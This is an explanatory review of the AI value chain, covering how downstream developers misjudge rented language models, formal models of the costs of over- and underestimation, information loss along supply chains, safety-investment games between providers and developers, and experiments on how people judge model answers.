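# How downstream developers overestimate and underestimate AI models, and who answers for it

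## The AI value chain and what each party can know about a model

Most AI products contain a model that the product's makers did not train. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, is software that its developers train on a very large body of text until it can answer text with text. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. So a company developing a product usually pays to use somebody else's model. The company's software sends text to the model over the internet and receives an answer, and the company pays for each call.

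The *AI value chain* is the set of organisations that produce and use such a product, from the training of the model to its final use. Many writers call this the "AI supply chain". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) distinguishes the two terms, using "supply chain" for questions about who depends on whom and who answers for harm, and "value chain", a term from business strategy, for questions about cost and competitive advantage.

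A company that rents a model made by another firm has to judge it from published scores, some documentation and its own trials. The company can overestimate the model and trust it with work it does badly, or underestimate it and miss what it is able to do. How common and how large are these errors? Who should bear the consequences: the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the product, or the people who used it?

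### Four roles in a clinic

A small company might make a note-taking app for clinics that turns the transcript of a doctor's conversation with a patient into a draft for the patient's file. The company rents a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the patient's earlier records and sells the result to hospitals. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) opens with nearly the same product and describes at least four organisations behind it. One trains the model, another adapts it by *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose), and two hospitals supply the fine-tuning data.

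The firm that trained the model and supplies it to others is the *upstream provider*. The note-taking company is the *downstream developer*, since it builds a product on a model it did not train. The hospital, which puts the finished product to use, is the *deployer*, and the doctor who reads and signs the draft is the *user*. The patient has no part in producing the note but is affected by it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a person in that position the *recipient*.

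The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the system, and gives that organisation legal duties. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, reserve "downstream developer" for those who modify a model by fine-tuning, by *scaffolding* (software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) or by similar means. This excludes firms that use a model without modifying it. A wider definition that includes them works better for studying misjudgement, because a company that only writes a page of instructions still has to decide whether the model is good enough.

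One firm can hold several roles in the value chain. OpenAI, for example, trains models, rents them out and runs its own chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one actor upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, so a firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. From more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, Cen and colleagues extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after they dropped names that rarely recurred. Their search started from 36 large model providers and could not find private deals, so it is likely to miss firms such as a small note-taking company.

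### What each party can see, test and change

In the clinic example the division runs roughly like this:

| Role | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream provider (trained the model) | Training data, internal test results, known failures | The model by itself, on tasks the provider thinks of | The model, its base instructions, the terms of service |
| Downstream developer (note-taking company) | Its own instructions and data, the provider's documentation, the model's answers | The assembled app, on whatever records it can obtain | Instructions, connected records, tools, sometimes the model through fine-tuning |
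| Deployer (hospital) | Its staff, its patients, what happens to the notes afterwards | The finished app, in a trial on its own wards | Who uses the app, for which visits, with how much checking |
| User (doctor) | The visit itself and the draft | One note at a time, against memory | The request and the final text |

The parties at the top of the table know most about how the model fails, while those at the bottom know most about how it is used. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that those who deploy a system typically cannot inspect the model and often lack information about how its maker trained and tested it. The provider may know little about the settings in which customers use it. Suppose the provider has noticed that its model sometimes drops a "no" in very long transcripts, so that "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain",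 but doesn't know that anyone feeds the model forty-minute consultations. The hospital knows how long its consultations run but hasn't heard about the missing "no". The note-taking company between them may know neither fact. Reed and colleagues observe that companies in this middle position are often smaller and less technically capable than the provider, even though they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs.

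Reed and colleagues give three reasons why nobody passes the warning down. The provider may keep the knowledge to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not have noticed the fault. Or the fault may belong to no single party and appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the note-taking company tells the model to keep notes short, and the model shortens them by dropping qualifiers. Neither the instruction nor the model looks wrong on its own.

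A model's instructions come in layers written by different parties. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over what the user types. The provider writes the first layer, the downstream developer appends a second, and the user's request comes last. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), most parties see only the layer they wrote, and some providers tell the model to keep the rest confidential.

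Neumann and colleagues then tested whether it matters which layer holds information about a person. They took six commercial models and 50 demographic descriptors, and placed the same information either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt. In a second test, the models ranked people for scarce resources across 40 scenarios, and using the system prompt could also move the rankings further from the baseline. Like any paying customer, the researchers could edit the developer's layer but could not read the provider's. Newer models may show smaller effects, but if the app puts a patient's disability in the system prompt and that changes the note, the doctor still has no way to see it.

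### Capability, reliability and the two errors

The hospital buys a product that combines the model with instructions, records, tools and checks, but published scores mostly describe the model. Many come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an assessment has to cover the configured system under its operating conditions, because a given safeguard may not have been tested with the permissions and components of the real deployment. This applies to a bad clinic note as well as to the far larger dangers the paper discusses.

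It also warns that a demonstration of ability is weak evidence of how reliably a system will succeed. Everyday talk about what AI "can do" combines the two, as does the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Here, *capability* means what a model can do at its best, given suitable instructions and tools, and *reliability* means how consistently it does a task correctly under the conditions of actual use. One flawless cardiology note in a sales meeting is evidence of capability, but reliability depends on how many notes are correct over the next four thousand visits, including those where a child is crying or the doctor mumbles.

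Misjudgement can be expressed as the gap between the true probability that an AI system completes a task correctly and a worker's estimate of that probability. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) calls these *p* and *p̂*. *Overestimation* means *p̂* > *p*, and *underestimation* means *p̂* < *p*. In the paper's worked example, *p* is 0.65 and the mistaken estimates are 0.70 and 0.60. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a formal model to show that the two kinds of error need not be equally harmful.

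Huang and colleagues define the gap for a worker facing one kind of task. A downstream developer faces many kinds, and model performance is jagged. The 2026 safety report, using evidence from before December 2025, describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. A developer can therefore overestimate and underestimate the same model at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app turns a rambling complaint into clear prose correctly 95 times in 100 and records drug doses correctly 75 times in 100. The note-taking company tests an equal mix of both and concludes that the model is "about 85% good". That average is correct, but it is ten points too low for the prose and ten points too high for the doses. As a result, doctors will waste time rewriting sentences that were fine, and too few people will check the doses.

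A company can make both errors about a single task. Suppose the same model would get 97 doses in 100 right if the app supplied the patient's current medication list and had the model check its draft. The company believes the app gets 85 right and that the model can't do much better. It overestimates the reliability of its product, which gets 75 right, and underestimates the capability of the model, which could get 97 right. *Elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full capability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, would reveal the underestimate. It would not by itself reveal the overestimate, because that requires counting the errors the app makes in its current form.

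Underestimating a model can also be dangerous, because the overlooked ability may be harmful. Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer can unintentionally raise risk when improving a model for a legitimate purpose also makes it more useful for a harmful one. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on toxicology records to get better notes about poisonings could also improve its advice on how to poison someone. The company may lack the access or information needed to notice, and the provider cannot be expected to foresee every such modification.

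### The accountability horizon

An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with in turn. Beyond some point in the chain, it can no longer see who does what. Cobbe and colleagues call this point the *accountability horizon*. The hospital, for example, knows the note-taking company and may know whose model the app runs on, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data or which cloud service the records pass through.

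Hopkins and colleagues represent the value chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a node and an arrow runs from each component to whatever its users build from it. An organisation can see only a certain number of steps back, and any interaction between components beyond that distance is a hidden interaction. In one of their examples, a dataset used to train the original model is also in the fine-tuning data. The resulting model may be overconfident on the overlapping data, and the downstream developer does not know to watch for this.

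Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no party knows or controls enough to assess an AI system's risk reliably. The assessment requires knowing how the system was made and what it is used for, but providers don't know its purpose and their customers don't know how it was made. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong way to govern such systems.

This argument is based on the structure of the chain, without a count of how often it holds, and it seems too pessimistic about testing. The note-taking company can run two thousand recorded consultations through the app and count the wrong doses without knowing how the provider trained the model. Because of the horizon, however, the company cannot be sure that the results will hold for accents, specialties or equipment that the sample missed, or that they will still hold next month.

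A model that works well today may not work as well next month, because providers keep updating their models and customers may not see the change or have the capacity to test again. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case similar to the clinic example. A firm updates the voice-to-text model that hospitals use for dictation. The update improves performance overall, but the model now gets a few medical terms wrong when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors go into the patient records. Another firm's product uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its estimates get worse. Doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Its maker changed nothing and may not know that the voice-to-text firm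 exists. Even if the maker had correctly judged its product's reliability through careful testing the month before, that judgment would now be an overestimate.

When a product uses AI agents, which carry out tasks through many steps on their own, the value chain can also lengthen while the product is running. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes agents that start other agents, so the chain of accountability grows faster than any one party can trace it.

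To help organisations see further along the chain, Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do, and that organisations track how data flows between them. They concede that checking customers and monitoring use reach only a step or two along the chain. Documenting a single model or dataset is of limited help, because much of the missing information is about the links between organisations.

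Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility should be shared because knowledge is spread unevenly. If the law puts the whole burden on one party, that party becomes liable for things it doesn't know about or control. In the sectors they study, they would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, and have regulators consider what each of the others contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the clinic example, regulators would start with the hospital, then ask what the note-taking company and the provider each knew about the doses.

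## Formal models of misjudgement and its costs

An example with invented numbers shows how a wrong belief about a model turns into a loss. A firm uses a model for a task in which a right answer is worth 1 and an uncaught error costs 10. Checking an answer costs 0.3 and catches every error, and the firm discards the wrong answers it catches, so they earn nothing. If the model is right with probability *p*, the firm earns an average of *p* − 0.3 per task when it checks and *p* − 10(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. Skipping the checks earns more only if 10(1 − *p*) is below 0.3, which requires accuracy above 97%.

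If the firm believes the model is right 98% of the time but its actual accuracy is 93%, the firm skips the checks and earns 0.23 per task instead of 0.63. If it believes 93% and the actual accuracy is 98%, it checks everything and earns 0.68 instead of 0.78. Both beliefs are off by five percentage points, but the overestimate costs the firm four times as much.

The difference comes from the prices. A firm that checks needlessly never loses more than the price of the check. A firm that skips checks it needed loses more the lower the true accuracy is, and at 90% it is already losing money. If an uncaught error cost only 0.4, checking needlessly would be the worse mistake, because it could lose the firm 0.3, while wrongly skipping the check could lose it at most 0.1. The loss also depends on which side of the 97% line the firm's belief falls. A firm that believes the accuracy is 96% when it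 is really 80% loses nothing by its mistake, because it checks anyway.

### When a larger model lowers output

Real checking takes time, misses things, and can be more or less thorough. Qi and Wang model a worker who has *C* hours and must decide how to spread them. Each project takes a fixed set-up time *t*₀. The AI then attempts the project, and the worker reviews the result for a time *t*. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where *s* is the model's scale in logarithmic units and *α* measures how well scale translates into success on this particular kind of task. The formula follows *scaling laws*, the empirical finding that a model's errors fall in a predictable way as developers add size, data and computation. The worker repairs a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is then

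R = (1 − e^(−αs−t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More review raises each project's chance of success but lowers the number of projects. The best *t* solves t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs+t). Once *αs* reaches ln(1 + t₀), it is best not to review at all.

Workers can infer *s* from the model's version or price, but they have to guess *α* because it depends on the task and the workflow. A worker whose guess is *α̂* chooses the review time that would be best if *α̂* were right, but the true *α* determines how many projects succeed.

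The table below applies these equations to an invented case with 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour, in which an hour of review repairs 63% of failed attempts. One worker knows *α*, another believes it is about three and a half times its true value, and a third expects nothing from the AI. Each entry is the number of successful projects.

| Share the AI gets right unaided | Accurate belief | Overestimate | Expects nothing |
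|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 5% | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 31.6 | 33.2 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 18.1 | 34.5 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 39.2 |

When the AI gets 18% right, the overconfident worker thinks it gets half right, which under the formula is just enough to make review look pointless. The worker accepts 100 projects without reviewing them and 18 succeed, whereas the same worker would have completed about 32 without AI. The larger model lowered output because the worker cut review time so much that the model's improvement could not make up for it.

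Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, and prove that it occurs whenever *α̂*/*α* exceeds a threshold that depends on the set-up time. Output rises at first, falls over part of the range, and recovers once the worker has no review time left to cut. Using data on how people generalise about models' abilities, Vafa and colleagues similarly found that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

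In this model, a worker who underestimates the AI reviews too long and attempts too few projects, but each improvement in the AI still raises output, only more slowly. In the 18% row, a worker who expects nothing from the AI loses less than one project. In the bottom row, the same worker loses almost eleven, while the overconfident worker loses none because skipping review has become the right choice. As models improve, underestimation can therefore come to reduce output more than overconfidence does.

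An employer's interests differ from the worker's, because the employer pays for the AI. In Qi and Wang's version each success earns the firm *r* and each project costs it *cs* in AI fees, so its profit is

Profit = [r(1 − e^(−αs−t)) − cs] × C / (t + t₀)

The firm pays a fee for each project, so it wants fewer projects and more review on each than the worker would choose. Overestimation widens this disagreement. When overestimation makes output fall as the model grows, profit falls faster than output because the firm is also paying fees on a rising number of projects.

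A mild underestimate brings the worker's amount of review closer to what the firm prefers. The two match exactly when *α̂* = *α* + ln(1 − cs/r)/s, which is always below the true *α* as long as the AI costs something. In the 18% row, if the fee is a tenth of what a success earns, the firm does best when the worker believes the AI gets only 9% right. Correcting this belief would lower profit, though by less than 1%. In the cases Qi and Wang plot, correcting a moderate underestimate could reduce profit, while correcting a severe underestimate or any overestimate raised it. Correcting either kind of error improves the worker's own output.

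Something similar can happen between a downstream developer and its customer. A note-taking company decides how much checking to build into its app, but it does not bear all the harm from a wrong dose in a patient's file, so it may build in too little even if it judges the model correctly.

Qi and Wang give several reasons why experience often doesn't correct such beliefs. Performance varies from task to task, and a new model may arrive before anyone has learned the old one's weaknesses. People also tend to find out whether the AI was right only when they followed its advice, so someone who distrusts and ignores it gets little evidence that the distrust was mistaken.

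### Whether to hand over the task at all

Huang and colleagues give the worker another option, which is to do the task by hand. A worker who delegates can accept the AI's answer as it stands or put effort into verifying it, and redoes the task after catching an error. If the worker succeeds with probability *p_w*, the AI with probability *p_a*, and verification catches a share *φ* of the AI's errors, a delegated task succeeds with probability

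p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating all of them or none. The options are therefore manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation. A small change in skill or belief can cause a worker to switch abruptly from one to another.

In the paper's default case, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employing institution gains 14 or loses 12, and its return also falls by three tenths of the worker's effort. If a worker cannot spot the AI's errors and needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand, manual work is worth 3.5 to them and unchecked delegation 3.1. A worker who judges the AI's accuracy correctly therefore keeps the task, but one who believes the AI is right 70% of the time expects 3.8 from delegating and hands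 it over. The institution's return then drops from 7.2 to 4.9, below the paper's standard of 6.4 for acceptable work.

If manual work takes 2 units of effort instead, the worker benefits from delegating even with an accurate belief, and the institution's return falls from 6.9 to 4.9. A worker who underestimates the AI, believing it is right only 60% of the time, keeps doing the task by hand, which protects the institution from that loss. Huang and colleagues find the same pattern across the range of skills they plot. Overestimation enlarges the region in which AI makes work worse for the institution. Underestimation expands manual work, which reduces both the losses and the gains.

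Accurate beliefs are therefore not enough when the person choosing how to work bears only part of the harm. A better AI may not help either. If its true accuracy rises to 70%, it is rational for the worker with an effort cost of 1 to delegate, but the institution gets 6.2, less than the 7.2 it got when the worse AI was not worth using. A worker who is good at catching errors does protect the institution.

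These models identify which errors are dangerous and where a loss turns into a gain, but they cannot measure how large real errors of judgement are. The five-point gaps in Huang and colleagues' example are assumptions, as is the range of *α̂* in Qi and Wang's plots. Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data from one clinician diagnosing 38 cases from a chest X-ray dataset. An answer counted as right only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%, in about a third less time. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They present the exercise as a way of mapping data to the model's quantities, not as a test of the model's causal claims. The exercise also leaves out how accurate the clinician thought the AI was, which is the number that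 matters most here.

### What gets lost along the chain

A downstream developer's beliefs about a model depend partly on what other firms pass down. Hopkins and colleagues use their graph of the value chain to study how that information degrades. A component's *parents* feed directly into it, and its *ancestors* include everything further up. A longer chain leaves more room for interactions between ancestors that a firm cannot see. A developer also cannot trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour to a particular ancestor, because training blends their contributions. And an upstream firm may change its model in a way that no downstream adjustment can undo.

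The paper's first theorem concerns explanations. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built on two services from other firms, one that extracts text from résumés and another that predicts the quality of each candidate. A rejected applicant asks why they were turned down. The explanation is a list of weights, each measuring how much the score would change if one fact about the applicant changed slightly. Popular methods such as LIME estimate these weights by querying a model many times with small variations of the same input.

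The employer can do this for its own part of the tool but has limited access to the upstream models. It asks the upstream firms for their weights and combines them with its own using the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the sensitivities of successive steps. Every set of weights is an estimate with some error, so each multiplication carries the upstream error forward and adds a new one.

For a single line of *d* models, the theorem bounds the expected squared error of the final explanation:

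final error ≤ K^(d−1) × (error at the top of the chain) + L × (1 + K + … + K^(d−2))

*K* and *L* are constants that depend on the size and spread of the estimation errors and on how sensitive the models are to their inputs. If *K* is 2, a chain of four models can multiply the original error by 8 and add 7*L*. With eight models, the figures are 128 and 127*L*. Hopkins and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so a better proof could not lower it.

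The theorem assumes that each firm's estimation errors average zero, have the same spread, and are independent of everything upstream. It also assumes that the models respond smoothly to small changes and only up to a limited strength, that the inputs to each model average zero, and that the explanation concerns vanishingly small changes. Exponential growth also requires *K* to be greater than 1. If *K* is smaller, inherited error fades and the bound levels off.

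Hopkins and colleagues also simulated branching chains of small neural networks, in which each model could have several parents. They ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each, and compared the combined explanation with one computed from access to the whole system. The two pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain got longer or wider. The typical error also grew, but the error for the tenth of inputs where it was smallest did not. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would consistently have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The data were artificial, and Hopkins and colleagues say the training conditions were not necessarily realistic, so the simulation is evidence that combined explanations get worse in longer or wider chains, but gives little indication of how much worse they get in commercial products.

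Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their result calls for care with any information passed along a chain, but the theorem covers only estimates that each firm recombines with its own. A provider's published error rate can pass through five firms unchanged if they all copy it correctly. However, that rate comes from the provider's tests, and the parts of a finished product can interact in ways those tests never covered. A downstream developer can avoid some of the compounding by querying the upstream models directly, but each explanation may take hundreds or thousands of queries, which the developer has to pay for.

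Choices made upstream can also limit what a developer achieves by fine-tuning. In a second theorem and an experiment, Hopkins and colleagues examine base models trained to meet a fairness requirement, such as equal rates of positive classification for two groups. A developer can undo the requirement by fine-tuning, but must give up some accuracy or some of its own fairness goal. The experiment used more than 10,000 image classifiers that sorted land birds from water birds, with the photo's background standing in for a sensitive attribute. The more strongly the base model's training enforced a fairness requirement, the worse the fine-tuned model's trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The developer's own choice of fairness measure made much less difference.

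A developer who doesn't know about such a choice could overestimate what it can achieve with its fine-tuning budget. It is less clear how far this applies to current language models, because the experiment retrained only the last layer of a small image model, and retraining more of the model might give a developer more freedom. The paper uses fairness as an example and predicts that other upstream design choices, including the choice not to pursue fairness, will have similar lasting effects.

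### Investing in safety or leaving it to the other side

Better testing and safety work would reduce many of these losses, but both provider and developer may prefer that the other pay for it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, introduced a game in which a provider builds a technology, a developer improves it, and the two share the revenue. Their later paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), applies the game to safety. The provider brings the model to safety level *β*₀ and the developer raises it to *β*₁. Revenue is *rβ*₁, of which the provider receives a share *δ*. Costs rise with the square of each party's contribution:

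Provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Developer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, the provider contributes *δr*/2*c*₀ and the developer adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/2*c*₁. Each therefore does more safety work when its share of the revenue is larger or its costs are lower. Both contribute too little, because each bears the whole cost of its own work but receives only part of the revenue it creates. Both would gain from keeping a promise to do more, but the developer moves last and would profit from breaking it.

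A legal minimum can make this better or worse. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and assumes an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Provider contributes | Developer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Developer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
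| Provider must reach 0.5, developer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 slightly lowers final safety from the 0.50 the product would otherwise have reached, and it eliminates almost all of the developer's profit. The provider knows that the law will force the developer to make up any shortfall, so it contributes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires for every split in which both sides receive something. Minimums for both parties can raise safety and both parties' profits, because they make the promise binding.

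The game assumes that the developer knows exactly how safe the model is on arrival. If the developer in the second row wrongly believed that the provider had still contributed 0.25, it would add 0.25 and expect to finish at 0.50, but the product would reach only 0.25, about half the legal minimum. Overestimating the provider's work could therefore reduce safety far more than the backfiring does, which lowers it by only 0.01.

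Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In this model one provider serves several competing developers. Only the developers suffer when accidents happen, but the provider can charge more for a safer model. Each developer invests

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where *n* is the provider's investment, *ρ* measures how well the provider's safety data transfer to the developer's task, and *k_m* is the level at which further safety work stops paying for itself. Developers cut their own spending as the provider spends more, but the total does not fall. A weak minimum changes nothing because developers would have reached *k_m* anyway.

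The two formulas differ in how the developer responds to what the provider supplies. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated developer adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a provider that cuts back lowers the final level. Tsoy's developer fills the gap up to a target. Which formula is more accurate probably varies between firms. A note-taking company that tests until wrong doses fall below a set rate resembles Tsoy's developer, while one that always tests for two weeks before a release resembles Laufer and colleagues'.

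In Tsoy's model, developers aim for more safety when accidents are costly, the market is large and safety data are cheap. The provider invests more when it has many customers, because one improvement serves them all, and with enough customers it may invest so much that developers invest nothing. It may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. The developers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately, so this doesn't happen. The model assumes that developers are identical, and it covers everyday errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

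In theory, firms with good products should disclose their quality and buyers should treat silence as a bad sign, so nearly every firm ends up disclosing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) argues that disclosure often remains incomplete in practice because AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations. Something similar happened with food labelling, where makers of healthier products disclosed voluntarily but makers of less healthy ones often did not until the law required it.

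The provider and the developers may also disagree about how open to be about the finished product. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing developers. In its model, policies that strengthen competition on quality, for example by stopping firms from making misleading claims, always benefit consumers and raise the provider's profit but reduce the developers' profits. Developers in that position have a reason to keep their products hard to compare, even when they have judged the AI model correctly.

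Liability can change these incentives by making a party pay for harm it could have prevented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party exempt from liability has an incentive to invest too little in prevention. It argues that current rules often hold the person who approves the last step liable, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. In the clinic, the doctor who signs the note would then be liable for a mistake that the note-taking company was better placed to prevent.

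## Experiments on how people judge what a model can do

The formal models take the size of a misjudgement as given. To measure it, researchers ask people what they expect an AI model to do and compare their answers with what it does. Most participants have been members of the public or individual programmers, not companies choosing a model for a product. The results therefore apply to downstream developers by analogy, more closely in some cases than in others.

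### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every question it will face. Someone who sees it solve a college physics problem will probably assume it can do elementary arithmetic, but will conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this pattern of inference the *human generalisation function* and argue that it should change how we score models.

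An ordinary benchmark scores a model like this:

Benchmark performance = Σ p(x) × t(x)

Here *p(x)* is the share of the test that question *x* makes up, and *t(x)* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In real use, people choose which questions to give the model, and they choose partly on the basis of what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p(x)* with *h(x|f)*, the share of questions of type *x* among those people would give to this particular model *f*:

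Human-deployed performance = Σ h(x|f) × t(x)

A better model can do worse on this measure. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A better model also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is usually easier. People who try the arithmetic model soon see its limits and use it only for arithmetic. When they see the better model handle advanced calculus, they conclude that it can do all mathematics and use it for all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, the arithmetic model correctly answers 100% of the questions it is given and the better model 67%. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair, some pattern of human choices will reverse the ranking in this way, as long as neither model is always right or always wrong.

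The percentages don't show how many answers each model gives, though. With 100 questions in each subject, the better model produces 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the arithmetic model produces 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The arithmetic model is preferable only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The respondent then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

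For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed respondents more of those. By the end, BERT ranked a pair that had changed beliefs above one that hadn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model being judged had answered correctly.

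Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of human judgements to score eight models. A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The weight on doubt depends on how cautious the user is. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of the answer is treating a wrong answer as 99 times as important as a right one. These are the scores for four of the models:

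| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who needed 50% or 90% confidence, but the worst for those who needed 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller model, went from last place to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. People see more right answers from a strong model, and some of the confidence they gain extends to questions it will get wrong. In one of their examples, Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

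The reversal is small. At the 99% level, the best and worst models are 0.013 apart, compared with 0.103 at the 50% level, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score is also a poor guide to total harm. At the 99% level, it depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues' rescaling gives a model very little credit for making fewer mistakes, though a hospital would care a great deal about how many it makes. The result therefore better supports the conclusion that people are slightly worse at predicting where large models will fail than the conclusion that large models do more damage.

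The respondents also had very little evidence, since they judged an unnamed model by a single answer. A company can test a model on thousands of examples before building on it, but one that tries only a handful is in much the same position as the respondents.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the reversal still occurs. The unevenness behind it did not disappear with GPT-4. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines using language models in place of people in behavioural research, cites 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues on what they call "potemkin understanding", where a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, people would expect a model that can define a metaphor to recognise one. People's expectations may also have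 changed since 2024, and Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting judgements over time for this reason.

### Judging an answer by how it sounds

People often have to decide whether to believe a particular answer, as when a doctor reads a draft note. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the chosen option tends to be higher when the answer is right. These probabilities could help users decide, but users normally see only the text.

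*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost between the probability it assigns to an answer and the text people read. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Some participants saw difficult multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and others saw trivia questions. All of them estimated the probability that each answer was right.

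Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two gaps, one of which, the *calibration gap*, concerns whether confidence matches accuracy on average. When it does, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The model's probabilities were much better calibrated than the participants' estimates, and on the multiple-choice questions the participants' errors came mainly from overconfidence.

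The *discrimination gap* concerns how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, and the participants between 59% and 60%. The explanations barely helped people spot errors.

The discrimination result is more convincing than the overconfidence result. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions across the full range of model confidence, including many on which the model was unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have looked overconfident even with a fair idea of how good the model usually was. But the choice of questions cannot explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

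In another experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation was 115 words and a typical short one was 34. People's confidence closely followed the stated level of certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

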